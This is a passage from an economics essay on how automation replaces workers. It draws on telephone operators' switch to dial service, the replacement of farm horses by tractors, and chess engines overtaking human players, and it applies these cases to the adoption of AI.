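The estimates also support partial automation less than the paper's summary suggests. Li and colleagues call partial automation "often the long-run cost-minimizing outcome". Krass, in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow’s Workforce*, reports that one of them, Martin Fleming, said at a conference that full automation is limited to "a relatively small number of tasks". This holds when each firm builds its own system, where partial automation accounts for 8.4 of the 10.8 percentage points, but with one system for the whole economy, full automation accounts for 95.8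 of the 99.6 points. If firms come to buy vision software as a shared service, most partial automation in this model would be temporary.

In the model, some visual work is only partly automated even when an industry group shares systems. Shared systems automate almost all the visual work of airport security screeners, or about 24% of their working time. The screeners' tasks involve at most 15 categories. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on two visual tasks with 250 or more categories, such as identifying species. Shared systems save less than half of that time and fully automate neither task.

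The economy-wide figure is an upper bound, because it assumes one system suits every workplace that does a task. But the model may underestimate full automation. Li and colleagues compared only small and medium systems, noting that very large models would easily achieve full automation on tasks of reasonable complexity. A firm that can rent such a model wouldn't have to pay the steeply rising cost of training its own.

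The model also leaves out the work of checking the software's output. An inspector who has to look at every part, like the clerk with the invoices, can't save 90% of the work, even if the software is right 90% of the time. Partial automation saves that much only if the software can identify the images it is likely to get wrong and pass only those to a person.

### When falling costs cause a leap

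The factory's best choice changes as accuracy gets cheaper. The next table shows the cheapest level of automation when all the software costs in the first table fall by the same proportion. The last two columns each add a fixed cost.

| Software costs, compared with the first table | No fixed cost | $100,000 a year to keep any inspectors | $900,000 a year to have any software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 0% |
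| 40% | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| 20% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 10% | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 4% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without a fixed cost, automation rises slowly from 90% to 100%. The factory stops short of full automation for a long time, even though replacing everyone would save money. When software costs 40% of its original price, full automation costs $600,000 a year, well below the original wage bill, but automating 95% costs only $130,000.

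The $100,000 might pay for a supervisor and an inspection room, which the factory needs whether it has one inspector or ten. The factory then goes straight from 95% to 100% when software costs fall from 20% to 10% of their original level. At that point, the more accurate software costs an extra $130,000 a year but saves $50,000 in wages and the $100,000 fixed cost. The cost of checking every part would have a similar effect if the factory could stop paying it only once the software worked alone.

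The $900,000 cost of engineers keeps the factory from automating anything at first, and then the factory goes from nothing to 95% in one step. Li and colleagues' model includes this kind of fixed cost but not a fixed cost of keeping people, so firms automate a large share of the work when they first adopt AI and then approach full automation gradually. Their results fit this pattern. Where industry groups share a system and choose partial automation, they automate 93% of the visual work on average.

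Automation could also jump without any improvement in the software if factories shared the cost. If ten factories split the $900,000, each would pay $90,000 and automate 90% of the work immediately.

### Why the last human step may matter most

The factory's remaining inspectors are a smaller version of the original team, but in other kinds of work, the part left to people affects the value of everything else. Economists often describe such work with an "O-ring" model, in which one bad step can ruin the product. Michael Kremer introduced the model in 1993 and named it after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

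Gans and Goldfarb's model is of this kind, because workers in it do their remaining tasks better as machines take over others. In his 2026 essay *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and can take more care over strategy. He connects this to a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%.

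An invented example shows how this makes the last step harder to automate. Making a product takes ten steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins it. One worker has ten hours per product. The worker gets a step right 80% of the time with one hour, 90% with two hours and 98% with ten. A machine gets any step right 95% of the time.

| Steps the machine does | Worker's time per remaining step | Products without a mistake |
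|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 11% |
| 5 | 2 hours | 46% |
| 9 | 10 hours | 62% |
| 10 | None | 60% |

The machine does a step much better than a worker who divides the day among all ten steps, but slightly worse than the same worker with a whole day for that one step. At $40 an hour, the firm pays $400 in wages per product whether the worker does ten steps or one. Automating the first nine steps therefore improves quality without saving any wages, while automating the tenth saves the whole $400 but slightly lowers quality. A firm might keep the worker for years, then let them go after a minor improvement in the machine.

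This depends on whether the extra care is worth paying for. Gans acknowledges that lawyers whose work is 90% automated might have less to do, and firms would then need fewer of them. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other in this way, forecasts based on the share of a job's tasks that AI can do will overstate job losses. Such forecasts could also miss a sudden loss when the last step is automated, because automating the tenth step raises the share by the same amount as automating the first.

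Machine speed can make automating the last step even more valuable. Suppose each of the ten steps takes a worker one hour, and machines do a step almost instantly. In a ten-hour day, one worker makes one product with no machines, two when machines do five steps, and ten when they do nine. If the machines alone can make 1,000 a day, automating the first nine steps adds nine products a day per worker, and automating the last adds 990.

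In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They call the slowest tasks "weak links" because even unlimited output from the other tasks can't make up for them. The economist Benjamin Jones gives an example in Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks* (2026). A computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't advanced by anything like that factor, because other parts of research hold it back.

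In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, because machines' productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. At that rate, a machine that costs the same as a worker today would cost half as much as the worker in about 23 years. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of US productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed the same after 1950. They call one of their measurements "heroic" because they made it by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines took over each year.

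In their simulations, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. As in the O-ring argument, the jump comes at the end of the process. The model also suggests that benefits may stay modest for a long time beforehand, even when machines do most tasks.

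People's role may also change abruptly when the last part of a task is automated. In Growiec's model (*Automation, Partial and Full*, 2021), better machines raise both wages and workers' share of income as long as an essential part of the task still needs a person. Once machines can do every part, people compete with them and workers' share falls towards zero. Growiec's examples are weaker than the theory. He contrasts the partly automated bookshop chain Borders with Amazon, which he describes as delivering books without any human input, but Amazon employs huge numbers of warehouse workers.

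Human error can end partial automation earlier. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who makes a decision with advice from an AI. A person who weighs the advice perfectly always adds something, so the firm never does better with the AI alone. But if a doctor and an AI both rely on the same shadow in a scan, the doctor may treat their agreement as two separate pieces of evidence. When people make mistakes like this, an AI above a certain level of ability does better alone. If the two rely on mostly the same information, the firm should switch to the AI alone as soon as it is better than the doctor, and the pair is never the best option.

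These late jumps happen only if machines can do the last step. Benjamin Jones expects automation to keep creating bottlenecks that only people can handle. If he is right, the jump might never come for the economy as a whole. It could still come in a single occupation, where the last step may be as ordinary as connecting a telephone call.

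## Telephone operators: sudden switchovers, gradual decline

In 1920 most Americans who made a telephone call had to ask an operator to connect it. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, had just begun replacing operators with automatic equipment and dial telephones. An exchange could change over in a few minutes, but the national network took almost 60 years.

### From switchboards to dials

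*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) traces this change through AT&T's archives. An exchange typically served up to 10,000 nearby subscribers, whose lines all ended at a switchboard. A light showed the operator that a caller was waiting to ask for a number. In a large city, this operator usually passed the call to a second one, who rang the other person and completed the connection by plugging in a wire. At busy times the first operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and the second 800 to 1,000. The first operator also timed calls and wrote the billing tickets.

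By the early 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up about half its workforce. Most operators were young, white, American-born women. About 4% of working women in that group were operators in 1920. Because up to 40% of operators left each year, a larger share held the job at some point, about 14% among those born around 1900.

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented automatic switching in 1889. He allegedly wanted to bypass the local operator, a competitor's wife, who was redirecting his calls. In later versions of his system, the caller turned a dial that sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved switches to complete the circuit. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s but found that it saved little money and worked no better than operators. By 1917 the equipment had improved enough for AT&T's engineers to recommend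 it for large cities, where they expected it to cut the number of operators by 70% to 80%. AT&T's first dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919.

Preparing an exchange for the *cutover* took two or three years. The cutover usually happened at midnight on a Saturday, when technicians cut the wires to the switchboard and connected them to the new equipment. Cities of up to 100,000 people typically changed all their telephones at once, while larger cities changed one exchange at a time.

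Dial telephones made up 32% of AT&T's network by 1930 and 60% by 1940, a rise of about three percentage points a year. The remaining 40% took another 38 years, partly because wartime limits on copper stopped installation. The last exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, switched to dial on June 4, 1978.

### The fall in operator jobs

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, measured how cutovers to dial affected local jobs. They searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for reports of cutovers and combined the dates with AT&T records and the full US censuses from 1910 to 1940. Their main sample has 2,845 cities that had at most 100,000 people in 1920. By 1940, 261 of these cities had changed to dial.

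They compared the change in each city's employment after its cutover with the change over the same period in cities of similar size that still had operators. Suppose the number of young operators fell from 100 to 40 in a city that changed to dial and rose from 100 to 110 in similar cities that didn't. The estimated effect would be a fall from 110 to 40, or 64%.

This comparison works only if the cities would otherwise have developed alike. AT&T automated larger and faster-growing cities first, but young women's employment had followed similar trends in both groups before the switchovers. The timing was also partly accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, waited until March 1939.

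After a cutover, the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators fell immediately and permanently by 50% to 80%, which removed almost 2% of the group's jobs in the city. The study of AT&T's archives, which uses slightly different statistical controls, gives a smaller estimate of about 41%, and 28% for operators over 25. Older operators kept more of their jobs because companies still needed experienced staff for long-distance calls, directory enquiries and emergencies.

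The national figures look very different. This table, calculated from the census figures in Feigenbaum and Gross, covers operators in the telephone industry.

| Year | AT&T telephones on dial | Young, white, American-born women | All other operators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | None | 52,400 | 20,600 | 73,000 |
| 1920 | Very few | 92,200 | 42,400 | 134,600 |
| 1930 | 32% | 107,800 | 74,300 | 182,000 |
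| 1940 | 60% | 42,500 | 110,200 | 152,700 |

There were more operators in 1940, when most AT&T telephones had dials, than in 1920, when hardly any did. The number of operators fell by only 16% in the 1930s, but the number of young women among them fell by 61%. Older operators must have stayed on while companies hired far fewer beginners. Over the same decade, the number of operators on switchboards at hospitals, hotels and large firms rose from 22,800 to 41,200. Counting them too, the total fell by only 5%.

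Growing demand for calls also hid the effect of automation. Between 1922 and 1937, the number of women the telephone industry employed per million calls fell by 28%, but Americans made 36% more calls. As a result, the total number of women employed fell only from about 208,000 to 203,000.

### What happened to serving operators

Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,500 operators from one census to the next to find out what became of them. This was difficult because many women changed their names when they married, so the researchers used family trees that people had built on the genealogy website FamilySearch. They then compared the operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

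In cities without a cutover, roughly a quarter of operators were still in the job ten years later. A cutover reduced that share by about eight percentage points, or a third. This drop is much smaller than the fall in the number of jobs because most operators would have left within ten years anyway.

Operators who might have made a career of the job lost more. Operators over 25 were about seven percentage points less likely to be working ten years later if their city had changed to dial. Among operators of all ages who still had jobs, a cutover raised the chance of being in a lower-paid occupation by about ten percentage points, and their occupations paid about 5% less on average than they would have otherwise. The 5% estimate uses typical pay for women in each occupation in 1940, so it doesn't include any pay cuts within an occupation.

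The censuses are ten years apart, so they also miss short periods of unemployment. A 1933 government report followed 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again, some in other cities, and 33 had jobs in other industries. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less afterwards.

About a third of the operators in the census had a page on the family-tree site FamilySearch, and Feigenbaum and Gross could trace about half of those women to the next census. They gave more weight to the kinds of women who were harder to trace, but this can't correct for differences that the census doesn't record.

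### Why later cohorts found other work

When a city switched to dial, girls who were still at school lost a common option for a first job. Yet Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in employment among these later groups of young women. The table shows how the jobs of working women aged 16 to 25 changed after a city switched.

| Occupation | Change in share of working young women (percentage points) |
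|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.51 |
| Restaurant workers | +0.81 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.52 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 |
| Sales clerks | +0.08 |
| Office machine operators | +0.05 |
| Other office clerks | −0.26 |

The changes for sales clerks and other office clerks are small enough to be due to chance. Women in their early twenties often took secretarial jobs, which paid about as much as operator jobs, while teenagers more often took restaurant jobs, which paid less.

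The evidence that overall employment held up is weaker than it first appears. A cutover eliminated operator jobs held by about 0.7% of all young women in the group, working or not. The estimated effect on their employment rate was almost zero, but the margin of error was about 0.8 percentage points either way, so the data don't quite rule out that every lost job left one more young woman out of work. The growth in other occupations makes this unlikely.

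Feigenbaum and Gross considered several reasons why employment might have held up. Young women could have found work by accepting lower wages, but wages didn't clearly fall, although the data can't exclude a drop of up to 10%. Young women also don't seem to have pushed other groups out of these jobs. Dial service didn't make businesses productive enough to hire many more people, either. It saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone, and telephone companies often raised their prices when they introduced it.

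They favour the explanation that employers found new uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor, for example, might hire a stenographer to take patient notes, and "medical stenographer" became a job title in this period. The work resembles medical transcription, where jobs have since declined. Restaurant jobs show no similar spread into new industries, so the explanation accounts for only part of the growth.

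Other employers also had to be hiring. In cities where the Great Depression was most severe, young women's employment fell after a cutover. Operators may have had better prospects than most people who lose work to machines. They were mostly white women with a good education for the time, office work was expanding, and many employers excluded Black women from such jobs.

### Why a working technology spread slowly

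AT&T had money, its own equipment factory and strong reasons to automate, but it installed its first dial telephones 30 years after Strowger's invention and took almost 60 more years to finish. City size explains much of the second delay.

Each new subscriber could call all the existing ones, so the number of possible connections grew much faster than the number of subscribers. With 1,000 subscribers there were about 500,000 possible connections, and with 45,000 there were more than a billion. As a city grew, calls passed through more switchboards, and operators had more exchanges to learn. A large city therefore gained far more from automatic switching than a small town. As the equipment improved and towns grew, automation became worthwhile in smaller and smaller places.

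| First cutover | Average adult population in 1910 |
|---|---|
| 1921–1925 | 116,800 |
| 1926–1930 | 43,900 |
| 1931–1935 | 18,400 |
| 1936–1940 | 9,100 |
| No cutover by April 1940 | 4,100 |

By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 7% of those outside the largest 500. The cities' thresholds for switching varied widely, like those of the firms in the first section, where a few more bought the invoice software each year. Santa Catalina Island had only about 2,000 residents when it switched to dial.

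The first delay had more to do with AT&T itself. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that operators were hard to replace because so much of the business depended on them. Operators timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped when something went wrong, so AT&T needed new ways to do all of this if callers were to dial for themselves.

Even telephone numbers had to change. Callers in large cities used to ask for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, and they could not enter the name on a dial with only numbers. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the numbers, so callers could dial the first letters of the exchange's name. The company also had to distribute new telephones and directories, teach customers to dial, and persuade regulators to approve new prices. Some exchanges needed new buildings.

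While some exchanges had dials and others still had operators, AT&T also needed equipment to pass calls between the two. Long-distance calls needed operators for much longer. AT&T didn't let customers dial these calls themselves until 1951, when it began a trial in Englewood, New Jersey.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a mathematical model to show why such connections can block automation. In an example with invented numbers, a telephone company spends 85 cents to connect and bill a call by hand. Automatic switching saves 10 cents, and automatic billing saves another 10. If only one of the two is automatic, someone has to pass information between switching and billing, which costs 15 cents.

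| What the company automates | Cost per call |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 cents |
| Switching only | 90 cents |
| Switching and billing | 65 cents |

In the model, switching connects to every other activity in the company. Automating switching alone makes calls more expensive, so the company waits until it can change the connected activities too, which may mean redesigning all of them. Demirer and colleagues found something similar for neighbouring steps in a workflow.

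The archives show what AT&T had to change, but not how many years each obstacle added. The first delay was partly due to the early equipment being no better than operators. The growth in engineering and clerical jobs after cutovers is only indirect evidence that companies reorganised their work.

AT&T was also a monopoly whose prices regulators controlled, which might have weakened its reasons to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that this caused the delay, because AT&T could use its spending on new equipment to justify higher prices. State-owned postal services ran the telephones in Britain and Australia, and automation was slow there too. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. Australia also started in 1912 but did not finish until 1991.

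### Local steps and software updates

Most operators in a small city could lose their jobs overnight, even though the country took decades to automate. National figures alone would have given them little warning, but their employer's plans would have been a better guide. Preparing for a switchover took years, and newspapers usually reported the date in advance. Robotaxis are spreading in a similar way.

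*To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies*, a commentary from the American think tank AEI, uses the switchboards to explain why firms may be slow to adopt AI. The comparison is useful for billing, regulation and other work that a firm has to reorganise, but weaker for the equipment. AT&T had to manufacture and install switches for every exchange, whereas a software company can send an update to all its customers on the same day.

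Suppose 100 towns each employ 100 operators, and a cutover eliminates 60 jobs in each. If one town changes over each month, the country loses 60 jobs a month for more than eight years. If all the towns change over in the same month, it loses 6,000 at once. Each town loses 60 jobs at once in both cases, but national employment declines gradually only in the first. In the second, operators also can't move to a town that hasn't changed over yet.

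Customers who receive an update at the same time won't necessarily change how they work at the same time. A firm that has to redesign its billing or get a regulator's approval may take years to use a new capability, while one that can fit it into its existing work may use it that week. If most firms can fit it in that easily, their individual steps could add up to a national one. Small firms might also have a shorter wait than small towns did, because they can share the cost of developing the software with thousands of other customers.

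Software could also affect the jobs that displaced workers move into. A telephone switch could connect calls but not type letters, so a young woman who would have become an operator could become a typist instead. An update that makes a language model better at answering customers' calls may also make it better at writing letters.

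## Farm horses and chess: steady progress and quick replacement

Andy Jones's December 2025 essay *Horses* concludes that a machine can improve steadily and still catch up suddenly with the animals or people it competes with. Engines improved by about 20% a decade, but 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year, yet a grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would lose 90% of them ten years later. Jones considers both replacements sudden overall, whereas telephone operators lost their jobs suddenly in each town but gradually across the country.

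His figure for engines is roughly right, but census counts and the chess rating formula both give slower replacements than he does.

### The decline in horses

According to the economist Brad DeLong in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, steam engines turned 0.5% of their fuel's energy into work in about 1750, 2% in 1800, 10% in 1850 and 20% in 1900. Their thermal efficiency therefore improved by an average of 28% a decade, slowing from 35% a decade before 1850 to 15% afterwards.

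For most of that time, better engines created work for horses. The essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how the opening of a railway between Liverpool and Manchester reduced the number of daily horse-drawn coaches between the two cities from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

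The tractor had the opposite effect. The table combines a yearly series from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) with figures from Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001). The last column is the share of farms' pulling power that came from tractors instead of animals.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Tractors on farms | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of pulling power |
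|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.7 million | 0.2 million | 4% | 11% |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 0.9 million | 14% | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 1.5 million | 23% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 3.6 million | 47% | 88% |
| 1960 | About 3 million | Over 4.5 million | 72% (1959) | 97% |

The number of horses and mules fell by almost 90% between 1918, when there were 26.7 million, and about 1960. It fell by 59% between 1930 and 1950, and even in the fastest two decades, 1940 to 1960, it fell by about 80%.

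The decline was also surprisingly even. Farms lost between 460,000 and 670,000 animals a year, on average, in the 1920s, the 1930s, the 1940s and from 1950 to 1958. The percentage decline sped up, mostly because similar yearly losses came out of a shrinking population. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports falls of 44% over the two decades to 1940, 46% over the next decade and 57% over the eight years after that.

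Horses in cities and mines did disappear as quickly as Jones says, but earlier. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates of 3.45 million horses living outside farms in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. The number fell 89% in 15 years, with most of the decline in the last five. Farms had far more horses, so this decline is barely visible in the national total.

### Breeders gave up first

Farmers switched to tractors much faster than the number of animals suggests. According to Olmstead and Rhode, from the mid-1920s on, horses and mules made up only 15% to 30% of the new pulling power farmers invested in each year, except at the lowest point of the Depression. Yet the animals still supplied most of the power in use in 1930.

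The difference comes from how long a horse lives. Suppose every horse works for exactly 20 years, and all breeders stop breeding in the same year. The population then falls by a twentieth of its original size each year and takes 20 years to reach zero, so the number of horses declines gradually even though breeding stopped suddenly.

Real breeders came fairly close to this. According to the USDA, the number of horses and mules under a year old fell from 1.6 million in 1920 to 574,000 in 1930. That is a 64% drop, while the total number of horses and mules fell by 26%. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed male breeding animals typically dropped by more than two thirds between about 1915 and the mid-1920s. As a result, the average age of working animals rose from about nine years in 1923 to more than twelve in 1935.

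Breeders were responding to prices. A mature horse sold for less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915, after adjusting for inflation. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a lasting 10% fall in the ratio of a mature horse's price to the cost of raising one reduced the breeding rate by about 7% to 9%.

Telephone companies adjusted similarly, keeping older operators while hiring far fewer beginners. In both cases, the number of new entrants fell before the number at work did.

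The number of horses also overstates how much work they still did. Csorba describes a 1956 survey in which about 15% of the remaining animals did no farm work or were only for riding. Two thirds of the farms that used horses or mules for work did so on fewer than ten days in the year. Some farmers kept old horses out of affection, so a horse could stop working years before it left the farm.

### Farms with both horses and tractors

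Most farmers who bought a tractor kept their horses at first. In 1940, 18.6% of farms had both, and only 4.5% had tractors and no animals. The tractors of the 1900s could plough, but they were too big and clumsy to weed between rows of crops. The Farmall, which came out in 1924, was the first general-purpose tractor that could. Rubber tyres, which one manufacturer introduced on its new tractors in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling.

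Gross (2017), who also co-wrote the telephone studies, argues in *Scale Versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* that the number of different uses for a technology matters as much as the number of users. Gross found that tractors spread only to limited kinds of farming until they became more versatile. Richard Ngo expects something similar of AI, with machines taking over one task at a time and people doing the rest, as horses did on farms.

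But the last step was quick. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses for anything. The share of farms with tractors and no animals rose from 4.5% in 1940 to 37.6% in 1954. The 1954 farm census counted 4.69 million tractors and about 4.1 million horses and mules, according to Southeast AgNet (2026). An individual farm might shift one task after another from horses to tractors over 15 years, then shift the last one when it bought a better tractor.

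Falling prices helped horses compete for longer. Each tractor reduced the demand for horses and for the hay and oats they ate, so keeping a horse got cheaper, even in regions with hardly any tractors. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, but the price of horses had already halved since 1920. Tractor dealers in California shipped the horses they took as trade-ins to the South, to keep them off the local market. Southern farmers therefore had less reason to buy tractors just as models suited to cotton were appearing.

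### Farm size and shared machines

Economists have often explained the slow spread of farm machinery by thresholds. The economic historian Paul David studied the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain, and found that it paid only on farms above a certain size. If a reaper costs $30 a year to own and saves 60 cents in wages per acre, it pays for itself at 50 acres. If many farms are just below that size, a small fall in the price of reapers or a small rise in wages could lead many farmers to buy at about the same time.

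Alan Olmstead replied that farmers shared machines. Two neighbours with 25 acres each could buy the reaper together and break even, though neither could alone. With enough sharing, the size of a single farm no longer determines who uses the machine, so the threshold matters much less. The factories in the computer vision example could also share the cost of engineers.

Olmstead later found the same problem with thresholds for tractors. In surveys from 1915 to 1922, at least 40% of tractors did some work for hire on other people's farms. Buyers also changed the size of their farms to suit the machine. In North and South Dakota, 44% added land, on average 139 acres. A researcher who used farm size to predict tractor purchases could therefore get cause and effect partly backwards.

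Olmstead and Rhode used state data from 1920 to 1959 to separate the two effects. They found that farm size and tractor use each increased the other. But growth in farm size explains only about 8% of the tractor's spread, and the fall in tractor and fuel prices relative to wages explains another 22%. Most of the rest comes from changes over time that they couldn't separate with this data, including better machines and farmers learning about them.

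Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, go further and leave out thresholds. Their model assumes that no farmer lacks information or credit, and that farmers can rent any amount of tractor time, so even the smallest farm can use a little. Farmers choose the cheapest mix of tractors, horses and labour at each year's prices and wages.

The model still reproduces the slow start and later surge in tractor use, because of changes in tractor quality and wages. Tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while the average real price rose only modestly. Wages mattered because horses needed more human labour than tractors did. Real farm wages halved between 1930 and 1934, which made horses relatively cheap to use, then doubled between 1940 and 1950. According to the model, there would have been about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s if wages had stayed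 at their 1910 level.

This is good evidence that adoption can be slow without reluctant or badly informed farmers, but it doesn't show that such farmers were rare. Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's settings to match the numbers of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960, so the real test is how well it matches the years in between. In those years the model does worse on horses, predicting a much steeper fall after 1940 than actually happened. The model assumes farmers rent horses by the year, so it leaves out old animals that nobody has replaced yet.

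In the model, steady progress can also lead to fairly quick replacement even when no farmer faces a threshold. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate that when tractor work gets 1% cheaper relative to horse work, the ratio of tractor work to horse work rises by about 5.5%. If farmers start out using equal amounts of both and the relative cost of tractor work then halves, they end up using about 44 times as much tractor work as horse work.

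This lets us test Jones's figure of 20% a decade. If the relative cost of tractor work had improved at that rate, tractors would have gone from a tenth of the work to nine tenths in about 44 years. Their share of pulling power actually rose from 11% to 88% in 30 years, which by this estimate would need an improvement of about 28% a decade. The comparison is rough, because pulling power is not quite the same as work done, but it suggests that tractors replaced horses about as fast as one would expect from steady progress in a close substitute.

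### The chess ratings

Chess allows a more exact test, because the Elo rating system converts the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point.

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead ÷ 400))

A player with an expected score of 90% against a computer is rated 382 points above it. If the computer gains 50 points a year and the player's rating stays the same, the player's expected score falls like this:

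| Year | Player's lead over the computer | Player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years before | 882 | 99% |
| Start | 382 | 90% |
| 5 years later | 132 | 68% |
| 10 years later | −118 | 34% |
| 15 years later | −368 | 11% |
| 20 years later | −618 | 3% |

After ten years the player scores 34%, not 10%. Falling from 90% to 10% takes a drop of 763 rating points, or about 15 years. If Jones literally means winning 90% of the games and later losing 90%, and the other tenth are draws, the scores are 95% and 5%, and the fall takes about 20 years.

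But Jones is right about the shape of the curve. The computer gains 500 points in the decade before the start of the table and another 500 in the next, but the player's score drops by only nine percentage points in the first decade and by 56 in the second. A player who watched only the results might well think the computer had suddenly started to improve.

The ratings may not have risen steadily. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* identifies a jump in 2007, worth a little over five years of earlier progress, in the records of SSDF, a Swedish group that rates chess programs. If programs gained 50 points in each of the other nine years of the decade, the total would be at least 700 points, close to the 763 required for Jones's reversal. Jones would then be nearly right about the size of the change, but the change would be a poor example of steady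 progress.

Jones's starting date also seems too late. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Kasparov (2010) writes in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that computers surpassed human players during his time as champion. If the best machine was level with Kasparov in 1997 and then gained 50 points a year, his expected score against it by 2000 would have been about 30%. Jones may have had ordinary home computers in mind, which were much weaker than Deep Blue.

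The date also depends on the player's rating. A computer improving by 50 points a year would overtake a strong international master rated 2,380 more than eight years before a champion rated 2,800. Players face the same smooth improvement but lose their advantage at different times, like the firms with different accuracy requirements in the first section.

People could still help computers play chess after the computers had overtaken them. In 1998, according to Bridgford, Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each side is a person working with a computer. In 2005, eight years after Deep Blue's victory, two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament that was open to any combination of people and machines. It is less clear when the best programs stopped benefiting from human help.

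Chess players also kept their profession. Stafford points out in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that chess programs on phones now play at grandmaster level. Spectators still want to see people play, however. Horses have kept some work for the same reason. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* notes that their remaining jobs, such as racing and pony rides, tend to require an actual horse.

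### How often technologies jump

Jones's argument needs only steady progress, but a sudden improvement in the machine could also cause sudden replacement. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such jumps in the history of technology. It measured the size of each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For a machine that usually gets 2% faster a year, a single 22% increase in speed is a jump of about ten years.

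Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare. When AI Impacts published this assessment, it had verified about five and knew of several other likely cases, but it had not finished looking. It counted only measures that people care about and on which there had already been some progress. Otherwise every new invention, such as the tractor, would count as a jump because the number in existence went from zero to one.

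A count of known jumps can't give an exact rate without the number of technologies that the researchers examined. It also leaves out smaller jumps that could matter a lot to a worker. For example, the 2007 jump in chess programs was equal to about five years of progress, half of AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off. At 50 rating points a year, a jump of that size would have cut a player's expected score against the best program from 50% to 19%.

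Tractors improved in several distinct steps, such as the Farmall and rubber tyres, but each took years to reach most farms, so the tractors in use improved gradually. General-purpose tractors made up 38% of sales in 1935, eleven years after the first one, and 85% in 1940. Even then, most tractors on farms were older models.

### Differences between horses and people

Horses could not look for other work, but their owners moved them to new tasks when there were any, as they did when the railways came. Nearly all of those tasks involved pulling or carrying, and the internal combustion engine eventually did both more cheaply. People can learn a much wider range of tasks, so a machine has to be far more general before it can replace them everywhere.

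Unlike horses, whose owners decided whether to work, sell or breed them, workers can refuse a pay cut, join a union or vote for licensing rules like the ones that protect court reporters. These actions can slow replacement, but they can also make it more attractive by raising the cost of employing people.

Some economists argue that people will always have work because of *comparative advantage*. Even if a machine is better at everything, it can't do everything at once, so people can do the tasks at which they are least far behind. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* shows with an example why this did not keep horses in work. In a day, a horse can plough one acre or move a ton of goods five miles, while a tractor can plough five acres or move a ton 50 miles. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor has time to move a ton ten more miles. But if that extra transport earns 50 cents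 and the horse costs 60 cents a day to keep, the owner is better off without the horse.

The same could happen to people if the value of their work fell below what they need to live on. Cheaper goods would help by lowering the cost of living. The price of hay also halved between 1910 and 1930, but a horse still needed shelter, veterinary care and some of the farmer's time. For people, much depends on whether machines make housing and other necessities cheaper as fast as they reduce wages.

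Jones's figure also describes a population, whereas a forecast about workers concerns employment. When horses lost their work, breeders produced fewer of them, but people who lose their jobs still need an income. The number of American farm workers fell by 45%, from 13.4 million in 1920 to 7.4 million in 1959, according to USDA, while the number of horses and mules fell by almost 90%. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that tractors had replaced the work of about 1.7 million people by 1960, roughly a quarter of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Those people could move to jobs in towns because tractors could not do shop or office work.

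## Adoption of AI across occupations and firms

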